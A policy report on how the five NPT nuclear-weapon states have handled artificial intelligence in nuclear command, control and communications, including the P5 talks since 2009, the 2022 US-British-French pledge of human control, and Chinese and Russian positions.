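# AI and other emerging technologies in the P5 Process talks on nuclear command

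## The P5 Process, nuclear command systems and what the talks have covered

The P5 Process is a dialogue on nuclear matters among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five countries that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Each of the five has affirmed in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear weapons. They have issued no known joint text on artificial intelligence and have not mentioned the subject in anything they have published about their meetings between 2009 and October 2026.

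### How the P5 Process works

Britain's defence secretary proposed the talks in February 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva, and officials from the five states met in London on 3–4 September 2009. Nine more formal conferences followed, the last in Paris in December 2021. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of documents on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduces the communiqués and national briefings from these meetings.

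The chair has lately rotated about once a year, usually around late summer. The country that holds it convenes the meetings and can suggest topics, but has no power over the other four. Sahil Shah's entry on Britain in *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a series from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calls the Process "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body". It works by consensus, so any one government can block a joint step. Undersecretaries or deputy ministers sometimes lead the delegations, and technical experts sometimes meet without them. Heads of state have never attended, as Daryl Kimball notes in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), an article from the Washington-based Arms Control Association.

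Progress is slow even on harmless subjects. The five set up a working group in 2011 to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms, and they endorsed its second edition ten years later. They also meet in private. According to the European Leadership Network's entry on France, most of the work "needs to remain confidential" so that members can talk openly about sensitive matters.

### From a warning to an order

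Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications links that warn of attack, help leaders decide how to respond and transmit their orders. Countries organise these systems differently and keep much about them secret, but one can follow a single warning through the stages that any such system needs.

Early warning of an attack begins when a satellite picks up the heat of a rocket engine, or a radar picks up an object in flight, and sends the data to a command centre. The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) is a policy brief by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It lists two uses for AI at this stage: signal processing, which picks a faint signal out of noise, and data fusion, which combines many sensors' readings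 into one picture. An intruder could do harm here without going near a weapon, by jamming or faking the signals or by interfering with the satellites and fibre-optic cables that carry them.

Officers then have to judge whether the attack is real. Software could help identify the object and estimate how likely it is to be a missile, but the danger is a false alarm. Because there has been no nuclear conflict since 1945, developers have almost no real examples to train the software on and must rely largely on synthetic ones. In conditions unlike its training data, it may keep running normally but give a wrong answer. An adversary could cause the same error deliberately by tampering with the training data.

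If the warning stands, staff prepare options for the leader. Decision-support software, which sorts data or proposes courses of action for decision-makers, could set out the likely consequences of each option and recommend one. The Future of Life Institute and its co-author point to evidence that users come to trust such systems too much and stop questioning them. At an online meeting in June 2024, summarised in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), non-government experts from the five countries raised a related worry that the people who brief a leader may have used AI to compile the briefing. The leader might then not know how much of it came from a machine.

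The leader then decides, possibly within minutes. If AI finishes the analysis sooner than an analyst would, the leader has longer to think. But if both sides use it to move faster, neither gains any time, and they may in effect hand more of the decision to machines. An attacker might also target the people instead of the computers, with disinformation during the crisis or with spear phishing (messages designed to trick a particular person into giving up access or information).

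Finally, the order travels over communication links to submarines, missile crews or aircraft. AI could monitor these networks for signs of intrusion and respond automatically. A successful intrusion would also have its most direct effects here, since someone with access might send a false command or block a genuine one.

Governments appear to be interested in AI mostly for the earlier stages. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five countries' views, found that all of them see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. It also found that all five endorse keeping "humans-in-the-loop", though it is unclear how far they agree on what that means.

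The phrase "human in the loop" has a fairly exact meaning in US military usage. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition that puts a person in the loop if the weapon system needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can choose and attack targets by itself, and can step in to stop it. If software concluded that missiles were on the way and picked a response, a human in the loop would have to approve the response before anything happened, whereas with a human on the loop it would go ahead unless somebody intervened in time.

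Both terms fit the end of the chain much better than the beginning. A president who alone can order a launch is in the loop, even if software detected the threat, classified it as real and drafted the options. A promise about the final decision therefore does not cover most of the places where AI could enter NC3, which are also where talks among the five would have the most to settle.

### The joint texts, 2009 to 2022

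AI, cyber operations and emerging technologies do not appear in the joint statements and briefings that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces for these years. The early conferences dealt with verification, nuclear testing, a ban on producing material for bombs, inspections and withdrawal from the NPT. They came closest to the subject of nuclear command in Washington in June 2012, when the American hosts showed the other delegations the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department office that handles notifications under arms control agreements. In 2015 and again in 2016, the five states agreed that further disarmament must take into account "all factors that could affect global strategic stability". That phrase is broad enough to cover AI and almost anything else, and the five did not specify which factors they meant.

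The texts from 2019 on are a better test, because AI in nuclear systems was by then under public discussion. In early 2021, a US government commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended that the United States discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China, but in separate bilateral talks.

None of this appears in the P5 communiqués. In Beijing in January 2019, the five states pledged to prevent nuclear risks, especially those from miscalculation and misperception. In London in February 2020, they reviewed five areas of work: nuclear doctrines and risk reduction, the glossary, the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The Paris communiqué of December 2021 has much the same headings but gives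 risk reduction its own.

AI is most notably absent from the P5's joint paper *Strategic risk reduction*, submitted on 7 December 2021 for the next Review Conference, the periodic meeting of all parties to the NPT. Strategic risk reduction means making nuclear war through crisis, error or misreading less likely by means other than cutting arsenals, and it was the most natural place in the P5's work to address AI. The paper has three main elements: dialogue to build confidence, clearer communication about doctrines and capabilities, and tools for preventing and managing crises. On crisis tools, the five wrote that states need mechanisms that "increase time for decision-making". They also named misunderstandings about new military capabilities as a common source of risk. They did not connect either point to software that speeds up warning and assessment, though such software bears on both.

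The paper provides for further work by a working group, with military and diplomatic experts, on nuclear doctrines and strategic risk reduction "as separate but related topics". It does not mention computing specialists. Doctrines and risk reduction have dominated the published agendas ever since.

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five issued a Joint Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races, which remains the group's best-known product. Its central sentence is that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, to deter aggression and to prevent war, and they repeated earlier assurances that none of their weapons are targeted at one another or at any other state. In a line that comes close to the subject of command, each government says it intends to strengthen its "national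 measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons". A faulty warning system or a hacked communication link could well lead to such use, so the pledge arguably covers both, but it leaves each state to choose its own measures. Two groups of countries that campaign for disarmament, the New Agenda Coalition and the Stockholm Initiative, replied within weeks to ask for concrete steps, but neither raised AI.

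The leaders' statement is the last joint text by all five states in the briefing book. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), issued later that year, does address human control, but only France, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it.

### The closed meetings, 2023 to 2026

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Western members have followed what Shah describes as a "no business as usual" approach towards Russia. The talks continued at a lower level, and any accounts of them came from individual governments and were only a few lines long.

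The United States held the chair first. Experts met in Dubai on 2–3 February 2023 to discuss reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the delegations included both diplomats and military officers, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023). They met again in Cairo on 13–14 June to discuss "strategic risk reduction, as well as nuclear doctrines and policy", according to a State Department press release quoted by Al-Monitor (2023).

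Eleven days before the Cairo meeting, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave a speech in Washington, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (2023). Breaking Defense reported that he proposed the five begin by notifying one another of missile launches, a step he called "simply common sense". That could build momentum for further measures, including keeping a human in the loop for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons. The United States, which held the P5 chair, therefore wanted human control raised, but only after an easier step. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, later urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French declarations on human control. The News International quoted him as saying that such a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context", which suggests that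 the five had not yet made one together.

Russia chaired the P5 Process in 2023–24. Officials met in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July, but Moscow's notices of the meetings list no topics. In an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2024), *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, described expert discussions on doctrine and risk reduction and complained that they needed "more substantive results". When the interviewers asked about military AI, Stewart cited UN talks on autonomous weapons and a US-sponsored political declaration that 54 countries had endorsed, but did not mention the P5.

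A meeting notice that lists no topics is weak evidence about what the participants discussed. AI may well have come up. For example, the US nuclear policy document of October 2022 includes a promise to keep a human in the loop, so an American official who presented US doctrine fully to the other four would have had to mention it. Public silence is stronger evidence that there was no joint declaration on AI, because governments make declarations in order to publish them. As evidence against a regular programme of talks on AI, its strength is somewhere in between. The five could keep the content of such talks secret, but they would find it harder to hide the programme's existence from the researchers who consult their diplomats, and several of those researchers have written that there is none.

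The June 2024 meeting of non-government experts is an early example. Its organisers had been in contact with the governments' disarmament ambassadors. According to their summary, the five states had been unable to agree even on a high-level declaration about human responsibility for nuclear decisions, and were cautious about discussing AI in NC3 at all. The reasons included secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature and, in some cases, denial that there was any risk. The experts thought the P5 Process was the obvious place for such talks and considered what should happen "if talks got started".

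China took over the chair later in 2024 and convened an expert meeting in Dubai on 4 December. *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024), a one-paragraph notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives doctrines as the only topic. According to the notice, the parties had "a candid discussion" and agreed that it was timely.

The official P5 dialogue did not cover AI and nuclear weapons, according to a February 2025 brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group. The group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), dated two days after the Dubai meeting, says the question was being discussed in "inter-governmental fora". Its only example is a bilateral agreement outside the P5 Process, reached by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The brief adds another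 non-P5 example, a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, where about 60 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, affirmed the principle of human control.

The brief mistakenly describes the official dialogue as one "between experts and young scholars", which confuses the government talks with the Young Professionals Network, a parallel scheme for academics from the five countries. It is more credible on whether AI in NC3 is already on the official agenda, since the project behind it had consulted the P5 disarmament ambassadors. The brief also recommends adding the subject to that agenda, which suggests it was not already there.

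Britain became chair in September 2025. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, it counted two meetings, the more recent in December 2025, and listed "nuclear doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps that could reduce risk". AI could have come up under any of these. According to Shah's commentary of April 2026, the best outside account of the talks, the five had mostly described what each saw as dangerous when they discussed risk reduction. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new measures, although both had recently been willing to discuss specific tools. The doctrine sessions were largely formal presentations, and Britain was wary of widening the agenda. Shah found an "absence of structured P5 engagement" on AI and urged Britain to include technologists in the delegations. That is probably the most accurate description anyone has given, since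 "structured" allows for the possibility that AI was mentioned in passing.

France's foreign minister set out an agenda for the P5 on 27 April 2026, the opening day of the Review Conference in New York, while Britain still held the chair. On 22 May the head of the French delegation, Anne Lazar-Sury, told the closing session that France would assume the presidency of the P5 Process "à compter de cet été" (from this summer) (*Remarques conclusives*, 2026). The April agenda was therefore a statement of intent by the next chair. It included measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the nuclear test ban treaty and new discussions on strategic stability, but not AI.

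The topic did not do well in the wider conference either. The last draft of the final document had weaker references to human control and the risks of AI than earlier versions, according to ICAN France (2026), the French branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and the conference ended without adopting any document. The United States did propose strategic stability talks among several powers on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. In June the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI and international security, in Geneva. Klare (2026) reported that the United States did not attend.

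In a July 2026 fact sheet on the human in the loop, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and "no active discussions among or between the major nuclear-armed states" on how to put the principle of human control into practice. This is the clearest negative finding, and it goes further than Shah because it also covers bilateral talks. Outsiders cannot rule out a confidential exchange, but the finding matched everything that people in contact with the five governments had written over the previous two years.

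It also predates the first known P5 meeting under the French chair. Officials of the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. They did not announce the meeting, which became public because several diplomats told the Arms Control Association about it on condition of anonymity. The diplomats said it was meant to help the five better understand one another's nuclear doctrines and postures. Nuclear testing was the subject of open dispute that week. On 8 October a senior US official repeated, at a public event at the UN, the charge that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. By November none of the five governments had said what their officials discussed.

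## What the 2022 US, British and French commitment covers

Of the five governments, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made the fullest public promise about human control. It is one sentence in a three-page working paper that they submitted on 29 July 2022, three days before that year's Review Conference opened in New York. In paragraph 5(vii), they undertake to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing ..." on the use of nuclear weapons.

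### The wording

The paper does not define "human control and involvement". Control suggests that a person can direct an action or stop it, and involvement only that a person takes part. The three governments promise both, so an officer who passes on a computer's output without the power to question it would not meet the commitment. It is less clear whether a person "on the loop" would be enough. Such a person watches an automatic process and can halt it, which is a kind of control and arguably involvement. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) write in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, that the meaning of the same phrase in a later document remains open. A common definition is harder to reach because nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorise the use of their weapons and in how secretive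 they are.

The commitment covers "all" critical actions without exception, but each government can decide which actions are "critical". Judging that missiles are on the way surely counts, while scheduling a radar's maintenance probably does not, unless the radar is out of service when it is needed.

"Informing" is the most far-reaching word in the sentence because it extends the commitment to the warning, analysis and briefing that come before a decision, where governments have shown most interest in using AI. "Executing" covers the transmission of the order and the launch. Read literally, the sentence does not cover the decision itself, presumably because the drafters took it for granted that a person makes it.

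"Sovereign" means that each state's own leaders make the decision. France took the same position at the 2026 Review Conference when it defended "advanced deterrence", its plan for closer nuclear cooperation with European partners, by saying that it would not share the final decision or its planning or execution. The paper uses the phrase nuclear weapons "employment", the military term for use, so raising an alert level or moving warheads would not clearly be covered, though either could alarm an adversary.

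The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The commitment therefore applies to any kind of automation and will not go out of date when the technology changes. But the three governments describe it as "consistent with long-standing policy", so in their view it required no change from them. It is also not legally binding. A working paper states its sponsors' position, and any of the three could abandon this one without breaking a treaty. Russia could hardly have endorsed the paper as it stood, whatever it thought of paragraph 5(vii), because the opening paragraph condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions".

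Other items in the list fill some of the gaps. In paragraph 5(v) the three governments say they maintain procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". A president with ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would technically be in control but would not have time for the deliberation this item describes. Su and colleagues take the two items together as a sign that some self-restraint in adopting AI is needed, along with backup systems. Paragraph 5(vi) concerns the weapons themselves, which the three keep under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. In paragraph 5(viii) they offer to work on secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states. A government that doubted its own warning could use such a channel to ask the other side. Adding more officers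 inside one command system would not provide that check. None of these items sets a measurable standard, such as a minimum time for a decision.

### Four illustrations

The following cases are invented, though some are close to what US officers have said they want.

Suppose software picks out a missile launch in satellite data and officers confirm it before the warning goes further. Warning is critical to informing a decision, so people must control this step, and the officers do if they can reject the alarm. But the 2022 wording does not require them to check the alarm against a separate source. If they only look again at the software's own output, their confirmation adds little. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an incoming American strike, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it had malfunctioned and delayed reporting the alarm. In an interview quoted in the Washington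 Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* (2023), Petrov recalled that officers had no rule about how long they could think before reporting a strike. The 2022 paper has no such rule either. It also does not address the opposite failure, in which software dismisses a real launch and no officer sees it.

Later in the crisis, AI might rank the possible responses. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports a November 2024 remark by General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He said he would rather ask a president for a couple of minutes to prepare options than for a couple of hours. Cotton was talking about faster planning and ruled out letting AI make the decision, but software that helps prepare options could easily be extended to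 rank them. A ranking helps to inform the president, so a planner would have to be able to reorder or reject it. The commitment's wording does not settle whether the software may discard options before the planner sees them, or whether anybody must tell the president that a machine did the ranking. The neighbouring promise of time to consider "courses of action" helps a little, since a leader who receives a single recommendation at the last minute cannot really consider alternatives.

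Once a leader has given an order and the system has authenticated it, software might relay it to the forces. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a symposium in 2025 that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for the message. He said that with signals travelling in a hundred directions, a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. Relaying an order is part of executing it, so if choosing the route is a "critical" action, the three governments have promised human control over something that, on Neuman's account, no human can do. The more natural reading is that they keep the promise if people set the software's rules in advance and a human crew receives the order. The wording allows both readings. It does seem to rule out a direct link from the president to the missile, because nobody would be involved in carrying out the decision.

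The hardest case is a conventional intelligence system. A model built to recognise vehicles in surveillance images might report that an adversary's mobile missile launchers have left their bases, and that report might influence everything leaders believe that day. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, cites a real example, Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that introduced computer vision into military intelligence. By his count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. Whether the 2022 commitment covers an action depends on what the action contributes to the decision, not on whether it takes place inside NC3, so the commitment covers the vehicle-recognition model if the model's report becomes critical. But the model's developers may not foresee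 that, and leaders may not know that AI contributed to their intelligence. The wording does not oblige governments to trace such inputs. The boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is also getting harder to draw. The Arms Control Association notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, so a state could mistake a cyberattack on the conventional side for an attack on its arsenal.

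### The national versions

Each of the three governments has also addressed human control on its own, and their statements vary in scope. The Arms Control Association collects the passages in its fact sheet on the human in the loop. Britain was the first, promising in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use the government makes of AI in its strategic systems. Unlike the joint paper, the strategy mentions AI, and "at all times" covers peacetime as well as a decision to use the weapons. But the promise is about control of the weapons and does not mention the information that reaches the politicians.

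The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, keeps most of the joint wording but replaces "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". It also refers to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so the commitment extends to ending a nuclear war. "In the loop" is the stricter term for a launch, but its meaning is unclear for a sensor or an intelligence analyst, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns selecting and authorising targets.

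Congress chose narrower wording than the Posture Review. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Its rule about human action covers executing decisions, not informing them, so software could assemble the whole warning and briefing without violating it. Section 1638 is also the only one of the American texts that is a statute. A future administration could drop the Posture Review's broader promise without asking Congress, leaving only the narrower one in place.

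The Trump administration has not done that. Its national report to the 2026 Review Conference keeps the promise of a human in the loop "in all cases" and applies it to both "informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The report drops the phrase "all actions critical to", which could strengthen or weaken the commitment. Officials no longer have to judge which actions are critical, but they could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough. France recalled the 2022 commitment in its own report, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

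### How far the wording travelled

In February 2023 the US State Department tried to make the 2022 sentence an international norm. At a conference in The Hague, it presented a draft political declaration on military AI. The nuclear passage, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, was the 2022 sentence with "we will" changed to "States should". The final version, opened for endorsement that November, does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, US consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The 58 states that had endorsed the declaration by November 2024 therefore made no promise about nuclear command by doing so.

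The Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a second summit on military AI held in Seoul in September 2024, repeats the 2022 wording and calls human control "especially crucial". Unlike the 2022 document, the Blueprint is explicitly about AI, but it is not binding either. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

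The commitment to human control has done worse in NPT meetings, where it began. *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), a paper by Argentina and 16 other states, including France, Britain and the United States, proposed language for the 2026 Review Conference. It discusses giving leaders more time to decide and understanding the weaknesses that "potentially disruptive new technologies" may create, but it does not repeat the commitment.

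The idea returned in different words at the 2026 conference. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many delegations supported this, but several wanted the text to cover decisions on use explicitly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). The draft's wording is closer to the British strategy than to the joint paper, since it concerns control of the weapons and not the information behind a decision. ICAN France described the language as weakened by the end of the conference, but in *One Day To Go* (2026), a comparison of the drafts, Elbahtimy found that explicit references to human control had disappeared by 21 May. A mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies"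 replaced them. InDepthNews (2026), a news site, reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts.

### Deciding last, on a machine's information

Shanahan's main worry is that even if the three governments keep their promise about the launch decision, the person who decides may depend entirely on information that machines have produced. Shanahan welcomes the consensus against letting AI launch weapons but argues that it draws attention away from the false confidence AI may create in what leaders think they know. An error in one model can spread through connected systems, and time pressure makes over-trust in software worse. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3, which is hard to reconcile with Neuman's statement earlier that year that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of it. Shanahan's concern holds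 despite this discrepancy because it applies equally to systems outside NC3.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that promises of human control create "a false sense of security". Operators may also distrust a system and hesitate when speed matters, leading to a worse decision even if the software works as intended. Other states have no simple way to verify the promise. Saltini and Pan would add a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, such as less than 1 in 10 million per year. They base this on US regulation of civil reactors, where by 1986 the target for a large release of radioactive material was less than 1 in a million per reactor per year.

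To test a command system against such a limit, engineers would draw an event tree, which starts from a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that false threat data appear once in ten years, that automatic checks miss them one time in a thousand, and that officers miss what gets through one time in a thousand. If the leader acts on every warning that arrives, the annual probability of an accidental launch is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million. Now suppose that the officers rely on the same software as the automatic checks, so they accept half of the errors that reach them. The probability becomes 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher even though the number of people in the loop is the same.

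Real numbers would be very hard to get, and Saltini and Pan concede that confident estimates may be impossible. They think trying would still be useful, because failure would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over the critical steps "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as over the decision itself. They therefore cannot say that AI in early warning or intelligence is outside their commitment, which is the best reply to the objection that it covers only the final decision. The objection applies in full to the statement Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan treat that statement as an echo of the 2022 paper, but it is narrower.

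How much this helps depends on what counts as control. Officers confirm the warning in both versions of the invented example, so a government could claim to have kept its word whether the figure is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 10 million. To distinguish the two cases, the three governments would have to say whether officers need independent evidence and how much time they must have. Shanahan suggests requiring US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. Su and colleagues suggest that future talks examine exactly how much human control is required and set red lines for the use of AI in nuclear systems. Because the commitment includes the word "informing", other governments have good grounds to ask the three how they use AI before a decision, but without agreed definitions, each of the three can claim to comply while applying its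 own standard.

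## What China and Russia mean by human control

China and Russia have not explicitly promised human control over the steps that inform a nuclear decision, which the three Western governments did in 2022. Their statements are shorter and more recent, and most appear in documents about broader subjects.

### The record in 2023

Alice Saltini's study for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, dates from November 2023, before any of the Chinese and Russian statements discussed below. The network commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the literature on China, France, Russia and Britain, and Saltini covered the United States from open sources. At the second of two workshops that followed, participants from all five countries worked through two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear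 command system or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many preferred to rely on traditional systems for both early warning and data analysis. The US State Department funded the project.

Saltini concluded that all five states rejected complete automation of nuclear decisions. She found the American position on keeping a human in the loop clear, and the British and French positions similar. She found China's position "somewhat ambiguous" and Russia's even less transparent.

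The evidence was thinnest for Russia. Saltini tabulated what each state wanted from AI in five areas of nuclear operations, and all five Russian entries rest on experts' writings, not official sources. For China, she reported an informal consensus among scholars, policy experts and some military officers that people would keep the final say, but no official statement about AI in nuclear weapons systems. Her finding that the five states agreed therefore rests partly on experts' views.

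### China

China made its most direct statement a year later, in November 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, so the affirmation does not depend on the American version. The two presidents also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully.

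The affirmation covers only the decision itself, not early warning. That gap probably matters more for China than for the other four states because of China's no-first-use policy. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, repeats that China will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". A Chinese leader who keeps to this policy can order a nuclear strike only after a person or system has established that a nuclear attack on China is under way or has happened, and that finding settles much of the decision.

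How much software could contribute depends on when China would retaliate. If it waited until warheads had exploded on its territory, it could hardly be wrong about having been attacked. If it launched on warning, while enemy missiles were still in the air, it would rely on satellites, radars and the software that interprets them, and a false alarm could lead it to break its no-first-use pledge by accident.

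There is some evidence that China is moving towards launch on warning. The United States points to the growing number of Chinese missile silos, and the white paper says that China is improving its strategic early warning and capacity for rapid response. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land", though his remark is not official policy. Su and colleagues found nothing yet that directly connects AI with any such move.

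The white paper is China's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). It is also the first Chinese arms control white paper with a full chapter on "emerging fields" such as outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. In that chapter the government calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". It does not say which systems are relevant. Nuclear weapons presumably are, but the chapter on nuclear arms describes China's command arrangements without mentioning AI.

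The phrase "unauthorized actions" is the best clue to what China means by control. In the nuclear chapter, the government describes a highly centralised command whose units carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission, which heads the armed forces, as exactly as possible. It also says that strict rules and technical safeguards prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. In both chapters, the danger is a weapon or unit that acts without orders. A system that obeyed every order but gave the Commission a false report of an attack would not clearly violate this idea of control.

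Even the term NC3 may cause misunderstandings. According to Su and colleagues, in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. A promise about NC3 could therefore apply to different equipment in the two countries.

China also objects to the way the United States approaches nuclear risk. Its white paper argues that the nuclear-weapon states differ so much in their forces, policies and security that no risk-reduction measure can apply to all of them. China also says that creating crises while asking for lower nuclear risks is hypocritical. It wants the other four to give up first use, and the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts before all five negotiate on disarmament. China proposed a treaty on mutual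 no first use to the other four in 1994, and in July 2024 it again asked for a treaty or at least a political statement. An American promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not meet the demand for no first use, since that person could still decide to strike first.

China's position on transparency, however, favours a pledge on human control. The government considers openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind under present conditions. A pledge about who makes the decision to use nuclear weapons would reveal a policy, but not how many warheads China has or how its computers work.

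The white paper does not mention the Seoul Blueprint or explain why China did not join it. The Chinese government rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by blocs of countries, which may include documents from summits like Seoul's. It may also have disliked the wording, since the Blueprint extends human control to informing and executing a decision. Xi accepted the narrower formula with Biden two months after Seoul, so the principle of human control was probably not the obstacle.

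### Russia

Russia has explained its idea of human control at greater length than China, though mostly without reference to nuclear weapons. Its main text on the subject is its reply to a UN General Assembly resolution that asked states for their views on military AI. The Arms Control Association dates the reply to December 2024, but the resolution dates from 24 December, so Russia more likely wrote the reply in 2025 as a contribution to the UN secretary-general's report of 5 June, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025).

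In the reply, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" but interprets control broadly. It wants each state to choose its own methods, including "means other than direct control". Its list of eight methods includes making a system more reliable, limiting its targets or the area where it operates, testing it in realistic conditions, training its operators and supervising its manufacture. By this standard, testing missile-warning software well months before a crisis could count as human control, even if nobody had to review an alarm.

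Russia wants "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to be able to intervene and switch a weapon off, but it does not require a person in the upper-level system. It says the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for that use. Making an official responsible for a mistake does not ensure that anyone can prevent it.

Russia also lists ways to make military AI less risky, including "prioritizing the use of AI technology in gathering and processing information" for military decisions. It presents this stage as a comparatively safe place for AI. That makes some sense because software that only supplies information cannot fire anything, but in nuclear command, false information may be enough to start a war. The three Western governments also see uses for AI at this stage, but in 2022 they promised human control over the critical actions there.

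In its reply, Russia rejects "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and several similar expressions, saying that they "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion. In a paper for UN consultations in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) also rejected the broader Western idea of "responsible" military AI. It asked who would decide whether a state's use was responsible, and by what criteria. It argued that such standards would leave those who wrote them free to act while holding back technology in countries they disliked. It also called the summits that produced the Seoul Blueprint "destructive".

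Russia wants states to agree on terminology before they discuss restrictions. Its concern is reasonable, since the 2022 commitment does not define its terms. But Russia also insists that each state choose its own forms of control and disclose only what it wants to, so its approach would be no easier to verify than the commitment.

Russia addressed nuclear weapons directly in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, quotes the passage and describes it as the first Russian statement of this kind that its author knows of. In the passage, Russia says that its president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that, "on an ongoing basis", people have "decisive" involvement and judgment in "the field of nuclear weapons". This includes "strict control" by the highest military and political leaders. Russia says this approach will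 remain constant despite "technological progress", but the passage does not name AI.

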